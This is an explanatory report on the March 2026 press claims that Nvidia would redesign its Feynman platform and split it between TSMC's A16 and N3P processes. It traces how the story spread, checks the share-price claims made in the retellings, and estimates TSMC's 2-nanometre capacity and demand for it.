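# The reported redesign of Nvidia's Feynman AI platform because of TSMC capacity limits

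## What are Feynman and A16, and why is factory space settled years ahead?

In late March 2026, Taiwanese business media reported that Nvidia might have to redesign Feynman, the AI computing platform it plans for 2028, because the manufacturer TSMC could not supply enough of its most advanced capacity. In one version, only Feynman's most critical parts would stay on TSMC's A16 process, and the rest would move to the older N3P.

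### Designers, foundries and wafers

Nvidia designs most of the processors that run large AI models, but it owns no chip factory, or "fab". Like Apple and AMD, it is a "fabless" company that pays a foundry to manufacture its chips. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC calls its processes "dedicated foundry" technologies, meaning that it makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own.

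This division of labour exists because a factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money unless it runs close to full. Few designers could fill one alone, but a foundry can by pooling orders from many customers. Each customer then depends on its allocation, the share of capacity the foundry promises it. Nvidia also uses suppliers other than TSMC. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of its March GTC conference keynote, chief executive Jensen Huang thanks Samsung for making the LP30, a specialised chip for running AI models at high speed. But TSMC makes the large graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the AI computation.

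Foundries make chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across, and count capacity in wafers started per month. A finished wafer carries many copies of a design, which machines cut apart into dies. Nvidia's dies are about as large as the equipment allows. The German technology site heise reports in *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* that each of the two GPU dies in a Blackwell accelerator, Nvidia's 2025 generation, measures just over 800 mm², and that fewer than 100 of them fit on a wafer. This is consistent with the wafer's area of about 70,700 mm², which divided by 800 gives 88 dies, before losses at the round edge. At two dies per accelerator, one wafer supplies at most 44 accelerators.

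Defects lower that number again. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work, and a simple textbook model gives it as e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. At an illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per cm², a die of 8 cm² has a yield of about 45%, and a die of 4 cm² about 67%. Real losses are smaller because designers rescue many faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. Engineers are still bringing down the defect rate on a young process, so makers of very large dies lose a larger share of them than makers of phone chips do.

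The same arithmetic favours chiplets, which are smaller dies joined in one package to work as a single chip. Chiplets also allow different parts of a product to be made on different processes, which a Feynman that is half A16 and half N3P would require. Joining the dies is called advanced packaging, and TSMC offers two main forms of it (TSMC, 2024). CoWoS ("Chip on Wafer on Substrate") places processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin base that carries the wiring between them. SoIC ("System on Integrated Chips") stacks dies on top of one another. Customers increasingly use both in the same product.

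### What Nvidia has announced about Feynman

Nvidia brings out new AI hardware every year and names each generation after a scientist. Blackwell was in full production by March 2025. Rubin follows in 2026, an enlarged version called Rubin Ultra in 2027, and Feynman in 2028.

Nvidia first mentioned Feynman publicly at GTC in March 2025. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang showed the roadmap, said that the next generation would be named after the physicist Richard Feynman, and moved on to business computing. The market research firm TrendForce (2025), citing other outlets, reported that the roadmap listed only a 2028 launch, an unspecified next generation of HBM, and the Vera central processor (CPU), which Nvidia had already chosen for Rubin.

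A year later, in his keynote of 16 March 2026, Huang announced a new GPU for Feynman and a new CPU, Rosa, in place of the previously planned Vera. He also listed the LP40 (successor to the LP30), new networking chips, and a rack that connects processors by both copper and optical links. Rosa is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped reveal the structure of DNA (Nvidia, 2026). In a later post, Nvidia described Rosa's processor core, Rigel, as faster than Vera's while taking up the same area of silicon.

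Die stacking and custom HBM also affect how the Feynman GPU would be manufactured. Neither appears in Huang's spoken passage on Feynman or in the written account, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists both in its coverage of the roadmap Nvidia presented at the event. heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) explains what they involve. Feynman would stack several GPU dies on top of each other, whereas Rubin places GPU dies and memory side by side. Stacking shortens the paths between the dies but traps the heat of the lower ones. Manufacturers have so far used such stacking at scale only for cache memory, which runs cool, while Feynman could draw more than 2,000 watts. With custom HBM, Nvidia can design the logic that controls the memory stacks and build it into its own processor. A foundry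 such as TSMC can then make that logic, which the memory manufacturers used to make themselves.

Nvidia has announced what Feynman will consist of and roughly when it will arrive. Huang did not name a manufacturing process, and none appears in the written account. The press reported that Feynman would use A16.

Nvidia described Feynman three years ahead because it is building infrastructure and its partners need "no surprises", according to its *GTC2025 Highlights* (2025). Suppliers are also part of the audience. In 2026, after describing Feynman's copper and optical links, Huang told the companies in the hall that Nvidia needed a lot more capacity for all of them. In 2025 he had said that Nvidia tries to take the risks of new silicon, networking and racks "in pieces". Feynman as presented in 2026 makes many of those changes in one year, even without counting a new process.

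### What sets A16 apart

A process, or node, is a generation of manufacturing technology. It consists of a type of transistor, the wiring above it, and the hundreds of steps that produce both. Names such as "3 nanometre" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now labels. For example, TSMC counts A16 ("1.6 nanometre") as a member of its 2-nanometre family, along with N2 and N2P. Some press reports call A16 a "1-nanometre-class" process, which makes the step from N2 sound bigger than it is.

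A16 differs from N3P in two ways. The first is the transistor, a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel of silicon. In the 3-nanometre processes, the channel is an upright fin with the gate around three sides. From N2 onwards, TSMC uses nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon with the gate around all sides. This lets the gate shut off the current more fully, so the transistor wastes less power. A16 shares this feature with the rest of the N2 family.

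The second difference, new with A16, is the position of the power wiring. On a conventional chip all the wiring lies above the transistors, so the wires that carry signals compete for room with those that bring in power. A16 moves the power wiring to the other face of the silicon. The factory finishes the front, bonds the wafer to a carrier, thins it from behind and builds the power lines on the exposed back. TSMC calls its version Super Power Rail, and Intel calls its rival version PowerVia. When TSMC announced A16, AnandTech stressed in *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* that A16 is a distinct technology, not a renamed N2P.

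The benefit grows with the current. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node* gives a figure of 1.4 kilowatts per package for Blackwell Ultra and a forecast of more than two for Rubin. Such chips run at roughly one volt, so 1.4 kilowatts requires well over a thousand amperes. The voltage lost in the power lines, which engineers call IR drop, equals current times resistance. At 1,000 amperes, a resistance of only 0.05 milliohms loses 0.05 volts, around a twentieth of the supply. At the 5 amperes of a phone chip, the loss would be 0.00025 volts. Shorter, thicker power lines on the back of the chip reduce the loss and leave more room on the front for signals, which is useful in a GPU with thousands of units exchanging data.

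A phone chip gains less from back-side power but still bears the cost of the extra steps. heise therefore expected that Apple, usually the first to adopt a new TSMC process, might skip A16 and go from N2 straight to A14, a later process without back-side power. TSMC likewise offers N2 and N2P for both phones and high-performance computing, but A16 only for high-performance computing.

TSMC's targets for A16 are 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than N2P, and up to 1.10 times the chip density. The speed gain assumes the same supply voltage and the power saving assumes the same speed, so a designer can't get both in full. Press accounts often give the density gain as 7–10%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* does so too, but it measures all the gains against N2 instead of N2P, which already performs about 5% better than N2.

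The gap to the 3-nanometre generation is larger. TSMC states that N2P uses 36% less power at the same speed and has 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, the 3-nanometre version that preceded N3P. Combining these figures with A16's gains over N2P, we can estimate that A16 would need a little over half the power of N3E at the same speed and fit up to about 1.27 times as much on the same area. N3P improves somewhat on N3E, so A16's advantage over N3P, which is what matters for Feynman, is smaller, but it is still large for a chip close to the limits of power and cooling.

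TSMC announced A16 in April 2024 for production in 2026. Reports now conflict on the date. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, reported in April 2026 that volume production had slipped to 2027. Soon afterwards, TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien said A16 was on track for the second half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's *TSMC A16 takes center stage at VLSI 2026* (2026), production will increase from the fourth quarter. These dates may be closer than they look, because a factory that starts up in the last months of 2026 delivers most of its first wafers in 2027.

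### The reports that Feynman would use A16

The claim that Feynman would use A16 goes back to a September 2025 report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be Among the First to Adopt TSMC A16* (2025), the newspaper cited unnamed sources who said that Nvidia was considering A16 and might be among its first users, partly to answer AMD's early move to 2-nanometre chips. heise wrote that Nvidia "is said to be considering" the process. Tom's Hardware was more definite, opening its article by stating that Nvidia would be the first customer, though it attributed this to Commercial Times and later added "if reports are true". These articles all rest on the same newspaper story, so they don't independently confirm it.

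In February 2026 the Korean outlet Chosun Biz also reported that Feynman would use A16, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 in Focus* (2026) relayed the report. So the press widely treated A16 as Feynman's process by the time of the redesign story, but the "original design" that Nvidia was supposedly abandoning was itself known only from press reports.

The report was plausible, and the plan it described would have been a change for Nvidia, which has generally let others try out a new process first. Its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs use TSMC's 4-nanometre technology, and Rubin moves to 3 nanometres in 2026, four years after TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometre chips. With A16, that interval would shrink to between one and two years. Nvidia would be adopting the process while few production lines run it and yields on very large dies are still uncertain.

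### From the choice of a process to a product on sale

The path from a design to a finished accelerator has six main stages. The durations below are rough industry norms, not figures for Feynman.

1. Choice of process. Designers commit to a process before it is ready for production. TSMC presented A16 more than two years ahead of its planned start, which gave customers time to plan products around it.

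2. Design. The foundry supplies design rules, the minimum widths, spacings and shapes that its equipment can reliably produce, together with software models of the transistors. Within a family these rules may carry over. N2P keeps those of N2, for example, so customers can move a design across with little work. Between N3P and A16 both the transistor and the power wiring change, and engineers have to lay the circuit out again. For a large processor the whole design phase takes two to three years, much of it spent on checking the design by simulation. Nvidia points to the cost of design errors that come to light late.

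3. Tape-out. The designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, which makes the masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer on the wafer. After this point a change of process means a new layout and a new set of masks.

4. Trial wafers. The first wafers need three to five months, because each one goes through hundreds of steps in sequence. Engineers then test the chips, and a serious fault sends them back to correct the layout and wait for another round.

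5. Volume production. The foundry raises output in steps while it improves the yield. Every wafer still spends several months in the factory, so an order placed today produces no chips this quarter.

6. Packaging and testing. The packaging plant joins the dies with the memory, after which server makers build the result into racks. This stage takes weeks to months and has a capacity limit of its own. It also has its own roadmap: TSMC (2026) plans a much larger CoWoS package for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM.

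Two examples show how long these stages take. Huang said in March 2026 that Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was taping out, so Nvidia allows roughly a year or more between tape-out and sale. TSMC let customers start designing for N3A, a version of its 3-nanometre process for cars, in 2023, and production begins in 2026. Car chips have to pass long reliability tests, but three years from first design work to production is not unusual for other complex chips either.

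Building a leading-edge factory takes about as long as developing the chip. It usually takes two to three years to build the shell and clean rooms, install the equipment and tune it until it produces good wafers, and some of the machines have long waiting lists. Converting an existing line is quicker, but it takes capacity away from whatever the line made before. Because an empty factory loses value every month, a foundry asks its large customers for forecasts and commitments years ahead and builds to match them.

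Suppose Feynman goes on sale in mid-2028. The wafers for the first large deliveries would have to start around the end of 2027, and the tape-out would fall in the first half of that year, which fits heise's estimate that samples could appear in 2027. Engineers would spend much of 2026 on the detailed layout, which is tied to one set of design rules. For a new factory to process those wafers, its construction must have started around 2025. Nvidia needs to know by 2026 how many A16 wafers it will get, because its engineers are already laying out circuits that only A16 can make. TSMC can still install equipment faster or convert older lines at that stage, but any further wafers for one customer in 2028 have to come out of another's allocation.

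## What did the March 2026 reports say, and on what evidence?

Two Taiwanese business outlets, the news site cnYES and the newspaper Economic Daily News, reported the redesign within a week of Huang's keynote on 16 March 2026. Chinese-language searches found neither original article, so this section relies on secondhand accounts, mostly in English, which may have omitted hedges or sources.

### Two stories, possibly from one morning

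*Nvidia Hits A Snag?* (Malik, 2026), published on the American investor site Stocktwits, dated the cnYES report to Sunday 22 March. The article appeared at 1:42 a.m. on Monday in New York, early afternoon in Taipei. TradingPedia, carrying an account from the financial site Investing.com, dated the Economic Daily News report to Monday 23 March. Time zones alone may explain the difference, since Sunday afternoon and evening in New York are Monday morning in Taipei. Both reports could have appeared on the same morning in Taiwan, and one outlet could have drawn on the other.

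The Economic Daily News story, as TradingPedia relayed it, was mainly about TSMC. Demand from Nvidia, Meta and other AI companies had filled TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and possibly beyond, and the newspaper expected TSMC to raise prices. Nvidia might therefore have to rework Feynman. TradingPedia gave no details of the possible redesign.

According to Malik, cnYES reported more specifically that Nvidia could not secure enough A16 capacity and was planning to change the design so that only the most critical parts would use A16 and the others would move to N3P. Malik did not identify the critical parts or give wafer numbers.

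A third text, GMT8 Press' news flash *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage* (2026), also of 23 March, may be closer to the Chinese wording, since it reads stiffly, like a direct translation. It explicitly includes A16 in the 2-nanometre shortage and describes Nvidia, TSMC's largest customer, as short of capacity too. It also says that TSMC, not Nvidia, plans to change Feynman's design. This is probably a translation error, because a foundry does not redesign its customers' products. Chinese sentences often omit their subject, so the translator has to guess it.

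| Claim | Economic Daily News, via TradingPedia | cnYES, via Malik | GMT8 Press, no source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2-nanometre full through 2028, possibly beyond | Too little A16 for Nvidia | Severe 2-nanometre shortage, including A16; queue runs past 2028 |
| Rival for capacity | Meta | None named | Meta |
| Prices | Increase expected | No specific increase | Increases for four years |
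| Feynman | Nvidia "may be forced" to rework it | Nvidia "is planning to tweak" it | Change of design planned |
| Division between A16 and N3P | Not mentioned | Critical parts on A16, others on N3P | Not mentioned |

The accounts are compatible. One refers to 2 nanometres and another to A16, but A16 belongs to TSMC's 2-nanometre family, so a shortage across the family could include it. However, the division between A16 and N3P comes only from cnYES.

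"Fully booked" is also ambiguous. TradingPedia uses both "until 2028" and "through 2028", but capacity booked only until 2028 would leave wafers available that year, when Feynman is due. And because Nvidia is one of the customers that booked the capacity, a full order book means that it would struggle to get more wafers than it has already reserved, not that it has none. None of these three accounts gives the size of Nvidia's reservation or of the shortfall.

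An earlier report is hard to reconcile with a shortage of A16. In October 2025, TechNode's *NVIDIA secures exclusive access to TSMC's A16 process, Apple surprisingly absent* (2025), citing the Chinese site IThome, said that Nvidia was the only customer for A16 and that Nvidia and TSMC were already testing it together. Malik mentioned this claim but did not explain how the only customer for a process could fail to get enough of it. One possible explanation is that TSMC has to share factory space and equipment between A16 and the rest of the 2-nanometre family, in which case Nvidia would compete with buyers of N2 even if nobody else wanted A16. Other customers may also have signed up for A16 after October, or the exclusivity report may have been wrong.

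### How the claim grew in the retelling

Some outlets that repeated the story kept the caution of the Economic Daily News version. The headline of *Nvidia may redesign Feynman AI platform due to TSMC capacity shortage*, on the aggregator page AllMind AI, ends in "report", which usually means that an outlet is passing on someone else's claim. Deep News' *NVIDIA May Need to Redesign Feynman AI Chip Platform*, on the brokerage site Tiger, attributed the story to "media reports" and said Nvidia "could be forced" to redesign the platform.

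Other reports described the redesign with more certainty. The firmest, The Technology Express' undated *Nvidia To Redesign Feynman AI Chip Due To TSMC Capacity Shortage*, opens by stating that Nvidia "is reworking" the design. It cites no Taiwanese outlet, although it includes cnYES's division between A16 and N3P and the claim that capacity is full through 2028.

The claim may not have grown steadily firmer over time. Malik's "is planning" is among the earliest English wordings, so the cnYES version may have been firmer than the Economic Daily News version from the start. But Malik also used the verb "tweak", which implies a much smaller change than "redesign".

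Four articles on stock-market and cryptocurrency sites show most clearly how the supposed change grew in the retelling. CoinCentral wrote that Nvidia "may need to redesign" Feynman, in a piece that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted as *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Falls 3% as TSMC Capacity Crunch Threatens Feynman Chip* (2026). Circlo described a possible "complete rethinking" of the architecture, and Parameter a possible "complete overhaul". The fourth article, from Blockonomi, appeared on MEXC's site fifteen minutes after CoinCentral's as *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Drops 3% Amid TSMC Manufacturing Bottleneck Concerns* (2026). All four give the same average analyst price target of $274.03 and the same fall in Nvidia's shares, and they make their points in nearly the same order, so they are almost certainly rewrites of one text. The many headlines about the story that week were based on two Taiwanese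 reports at most.

Some retellings also misdate Feynman's unveiling. CoinCentral, Circlo and The Technology Express place it at the GTC conference of March 2026, but Nvidia had put Feynman on its roadmap a year earlier, as TrendForce's *GTC 2025* (2025) recorded. TradingPedia and Deep News have the right year. The mistake is easy to make because Huang described Feynman in more detail in 2026, but the wrong date suggests that Nvidia presented a design and abandoned it a week later. Huang named no manufacturing process in the 2026 keynote, so there was no announced choice of process to abandon.

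CoinCentral also wrote that Nvidia had secured A16 capacity for Rubin Ultra and for the GPU generations after Vera Rubin. The Rubin Ultra claim conflicts with a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce, that the chip will use N3P. The claim about later generations conflicts with CoinCentral's own story, because Feynman is the generation after Rubin. Nvidia can't have secured capacity for Feynman and also face a redesign for lack of capacity, unless it secured only part of what it needed. Blockonomi and Circlo copied CoinCentral's claim about A16. All three also wrote that Nvidia reportedly holds around 20% of TSMC's advanced capacity, but they did not specify which processes or years that covers, so readers can't tell from the figure how many 2-nanometre wafers Nvidia has reserved for 2028.

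The Technology Express made two additions that matter more. It said that deliveries of Feynman might stretch into 2029 or 2030, but it named no source for this, and the accounts by Malik, TradingPedia and GMT8 Press contain nothing like it. It also said that Nvidia originally designed Feynman to rely entirely on A16. Earlier press reports had linked Feynman to A16, but a GPU "on A16" can still have other dies made on older processes. If Nvidia always meant to mix processes, part of what cnYES described may have been in the original plan.

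### Did Nvidia's shares fall on the news?

CoinCentral reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3.28% and TSMC's fell 2.82% "on the news" on Monday 23 March. Blockonomi also gave the 3.28% figure, but as Nvidia's loss at Monday's close.

Nvidia's shares rose that day. The daily prices on the TensorWave Stock Dashboard (2026) are:

| Trading day | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 March | $178.56 | −1.02% |
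| Friday 20 March | $172.70 | −3.28% |
| Monday 23 March | $175.64 | +1.70% |
| Tuesday 24 March | $175.20 | −0.25% |

The 3.28% fall happened on Friday, before either Taiwanese report was published, going by the dates in the relays. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) gives the same closing price for Friday. CoinCentral also put the potential gain to the $274.03 price target at 58.7%, which implies a starting price of about $172.70, matching Friday's close. From Monday's close, the gain would have been 56%. The writer probably took the latest figures from a stock page before Monday's opening, when they were still Friday's, and assumed that they showed the market's response. TSMC's 2.82% may have the same origin.

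The time stamps support this explanation but don't prove it. MEXC's copies of the CoinCentral and Blockonomi articles are stamped 17:33 and 17:48 on 23 March, with no time zone. If that is Singapore or Taipei time, it was about 5:30 a.m. in New York, four hours before trading began. If it is Universal Time, the market was still open and there was no closing price. If it is New York time, the session had ended with Nvidia up 1.70%. Blockonomi's statement about the close is wrong in all three cases.

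Malik, writing before Monday's trading, linked the previous week's fall in Nvidia's shares, about 6% over four sessions, to market turmoil over the war between the United States and Iran. On Monday President Trump said that the two countries had held talks about ending the war, and share prices recovered. The S&P 500 rose 1.1%, its best day since the war began, and the Nasdaq composite rose 1.4%, according to the Associated Press report *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/23/2026* (2026), carried by WTOP. Nvidia rose by as much as 3.1% during the day. *Nvidia stock rebounds around 3%* (Roshan, 2026) and Benzinga's *What's Going On With Nvidia Stock Monday?* (2026) both attributed this to the wider rally.

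Nvidia's shares rose slightly more than either index on the day the redesign story spread. The story may still have held them back a little, since one day's prices aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the war news. There is no sign of a sell-off, and even a sell-off would have been poor evidence about Feynman, because investors had read the same relayed reports as everyone else.

### Who could have known?

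Malik reported that cnYES cited "industry reports". Articles relaying the Economic Daily News report do not name a person, company or document as its source either. In Taiwanese business journalism, a phrase like "industry reports" can refer to anything from an engineer at a supplier to a stockbroker's research note, and readers cannot tell which.

Anonymous sourcing is normal in this field, and Taiwanese reporters are well placed to find sources. Many of the companies that supply TSMC with equipment and materials, or that package and test its chips, are in Taiwan, and their staff see orders long before the public does. But each company sees only its own part of the supply chain, and some stand to gain from the story, because talk of scarce capacity and rising prices tends to help the shares of TSMC and its suppliers.

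Many people could know that TSMC's 2-nanometre lines are full, including equipment makers and any customer whose request for wafers TSMC has turned down. Far fewer could know, two years ahead, which process will be used for each die of an unreleased Nvidia product. They would have to work at Nvidia, at TSMC, or at a firm already preparing Feynman's packaging or design tools. cnYES may have had such a source, but its attribution to "industry reports" is no evidence that it did.

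Other reports from the same month support the claim of a shortage but not the claim of a redesign. By mid-March, a chip-industry newsletter had published Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, based on its own unnamed contacts. It also noted that analysts at banks including Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan considered TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity sold out well into 2027. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 12 March, lists shortages of 3-nanometre wafers among the industry's main constraints. These reports make it believable that Nvidia could not get all the A16 wafers it wanted. They also make the reported remedy less obvious, because N3P is a 3-nanometre process and was also in short supply, at least in the near term.

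On 31 March the Korea Herald reported that customers including Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. According to Benzinga's *TSMC's Supply Squeeze Through 2028 Could Be This Chipmaker's Big Break* (2026), which relayed the story, it was again based on "industry reports". Those could well be the Taiwanese stories of the week before, so the article may not be independent confirmation of the shortage.

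The premise that Feynman would use A16 also rested on unnamed sources. No confirmation or denial of the redesign by Nvidia or TSMC turned up in coverage from March and April 2026. That tells us little, since chip companies seldom discuss unreleased designs and TSMC generally declines to comment on individual customers. At TSMC's technology symposium in April, senior vice president Cliff Hou said that the company's total 2-nanometre capacity would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). There could still be a shortage if demand grows faster, and the figure doesn't show how much of the new capacity Nvidia will get.

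### How earlier reports of this kind turned out

Two earlier stories can be at least partly checked against later events. They are too few to give a success rate for Taiwanese supply-chain reporting, and they come from different outlets from the two behind the Feynman story.

In the first, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported that TSMC might postpone mass production of its 2-nanometre process to 2026. AleksandarK relayed the story on the hardware site TechPowerUp in *TSMC Could Delay 2 nm Mass Production to 2026*, calling it a rumour and mentioning the change of transistor type as a possible reason. The delay did not happen. Focus Taiwan reported that production began in the fourth quarter of 2025. TechNews had written only that TSMC "could" delay, so its report was not strictly false, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it for planning.

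The second story concerns Rubin, and both accounts of it came from Commercial Times. In March 2026 the newspaper, citing supply-chain sources, reported that planned wafer starts for Rubin had fallen because too little of the new HBM4 memory was available. Benzinga's English headline, *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short*, presented this as a possible delay of the product. At around the same time, TrendForce relayed a Commercial Times report that Nvidia had shifted wafer starts towards the older Blackwell generation without cutting its orders. The accounts can both be true if Nvidia moved wafers from Rubin to Blackwell and kept the total unchanged. In August, within the half-year in which Nvidia had planned to ship Vera Rubin, DIGITIMES described it as entering mass production. The product was therefore not visibly late, though it may have started in smaller volumes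 than Nvidia first intended.

In the Rubin case, the sources seem to have seen a real change in the wafer plan, but the headline overstated the problem. The Feynman story could have arisen in the same way. Someone in the supply chain may have learned that Nvidia was reserving N3P wafers for some of Feynman's dies, which would be ordinary planning for a chiplet-based product. Reporters who believed that all of Feynman would use A16 would then have mistaken this for a redesign.

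## How short of advanced capacity was TSMC?

The shortage is much better documented than the redesign, because TSMC's executives described it to investors. According to a machine summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, management said in January 2026, before the Taiwanese reports, that the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity. In April, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected supply to stay very tight.

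Wei went further in July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A Deutsche Bank analyst said his team assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". TSMC does not publish its capacity for individual processes, so the wafer counts in this section are outside estimates or calculations based on them.

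### How many 2-nanometre wafers can TSMC make?

Five TSMC fabs were to make 2-nanometre chips in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, according to The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028*. NewKerala's *TSMC Sees 70% Annual Growth in 2nm Chip Capacity Through 2028* adds that first-year output would be 45% higher than the 3-nanometre generation's.

Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and notes that other estimates run as high as 140,000. The 90,000 figure is weak evidence because the article is an AI-assisted summary of other coverage and seems to derive the number from the 45% figure, which concerns output over a year, not capacity at the end of one. Its listed sources include a Tom's Hardware article, Shilov's (2026) *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.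 DQ India's *TSMC the center of the semiconductor universe* gives an older, lower figure of more than 60,000 wafers a month from four fabs by 2026.

TSMC's revenue provides a rough check. The 2-nanometre process brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, when total revenue was $46.7 billion. Third-quarter 2-nanometre revenue was therefore at most $3.7 billion, which equals about 41,000 delivered wafers a month at an assumed price of $30,000 each. TSMC started making those wafers several months earlier, so 90,000 starts a month by December is plausible, but 140,000 would require a very rapid increase.

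Applied to the two estimates, the 70% annual growth that TSMC announced in April gives the following wafers per month:

| Starting estimate | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90,000 | 153,000 | 260,000 |
| Higher | 140,000 | 238,000 | 405,000 |

When an analyst asked in July whether the 70% still held, Wei said the number was now bigger but not by how much. In October he said that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027, according to the Chinese transcript in Zhang (张), *台积电法说会*. This may not be another increase in the forecast, because annual capacity can more than double even if year-end capacity grows by only 70%. For example, if capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 90,000 wafers a month during 2026 and then to 153,000 during 2027, the average for the year would go from 55,000 to about 121,000.

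TSMC has also raised its spending. It planned capital expenditure of $52–56 billion for 2026, pointed to the top of that range in April, and raised the range to $60–64 billion in July. It had spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand and secondly to higher equipment prices, so part of the increase won't add capacity. TSMC also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion, but gave no schedule. In October, it left the 2026 budget unchanged, and Wei said nearly 20 factories were under construction. For 2027, Zhang cites capital expenditure forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS.

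Little of this money will help with Feynman's first wafers, which have to come from factories that TSMC began by about 2025. Wei said in April that a new fab takes one to two years after construction to reach full output, so even a fab begun in July 2026 would contribute little before 2029. TSMC did start many factories around 2025. Senior vice president Cliff Hou said it would build nine facilities that year, eight of them wafer fabs, up from an average of five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to 3dtested's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article.

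Some reports of new fabs are too optimistic about timing. TechNode's *TSMC to expand 2nm capacity to 10 fabs* (2025) relayed a Chinese report that TSMC would add three 2-nanometre fabs in Tainan, at about $9.3 billion each, with a combined output above 100,000 wafers a month. It gives a start date of 2026, which is hard to believe for fabs that were still being planned in November 2025.

The N2 family will also have to compete with its successor, A14, which TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because the first factories need to be close to the research teams.

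### Who else wanted the wafers?

TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* gives the most detailed account of the queue, relaying reports from Commercial Times and the hardware site Wccftech. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are AI chips that the two companies design for their own data centres.

| Customer | Reported use of 2-nanometre capacity | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|
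| Apple | More than half of initial capacity | 2026 |
| Qualcomm | Main customer alongside Apple | 2026 |
| AMD | CPUs, then MI-series GPUs | CPUs from 2026, GPUs from 2027 |
| Google | Eighth-generation TPU | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium 4 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Nvidia | Feynman, on A16 | 2028 |

These press reports rely on unnamed sources, and some differ from other research. For example, Chiam and colleagues expect Google's eighth-generation TPUs to stay on N3. Meta's place in the queue is the least certain. The March reports named it as a rival for 2-nanometre wafers, but TrendForce's account omits it, and Chiam and colleagues say its MTIA chips are moving to N3 at much lower volumes than Google's or Amazon's chips.

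Apple's reported share refers to the first wafers from the new lines, so it is a smaller obstacle to Feynman than the figure suggests. If Apple took 50,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and the same number two years later, its share would fall from over half to under a fifth of capacity on the lower estimate. By 2028 Nvidia's main competitors for capacity would be other makers of AI chips, whose dies are large and whose orders are growing. In July TSMC also reported new demand from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and need more CPUs in the data centre. Wei said that almost all the suppliers of those CPUs are TSMC customers, and that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so that the numbers of CPUs and accelerators stay in balance.

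The queue for capacity seems likely to lengthen. Design & Reuse reported that customers had finalised about 25 chip designs for 2-nanometre processes and had more than 70 others in development. These counts don't show how many wafers customers will need, since a single iPhone processor may use more wafers than a dozen specialised chips combined. But many of the designs in development will need capacity in 2027 and 2028, when Nvidia wants it for Feynman.

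In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, that customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng [郑], 2026). The Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (Park [박], 2026) is more definite, saying that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The two reports may reflect different answers on the same call, with the Korean report covering 2027 and Wei's uncertainty applying to the longer term.

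### Why N3 was short too

Moving part of Feynman to N3P would reduce the number of A16 wafers Nvidia needs, but Nvidia would then have to compete for N3 capacity as well. Phones and PCs used most of TSMC's N3 capacity until 2025. In 2026, nearly all the large AI accelerators moved to N3, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium 3. Nvidia's Vera CPU and some of its networking chips also use N3. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

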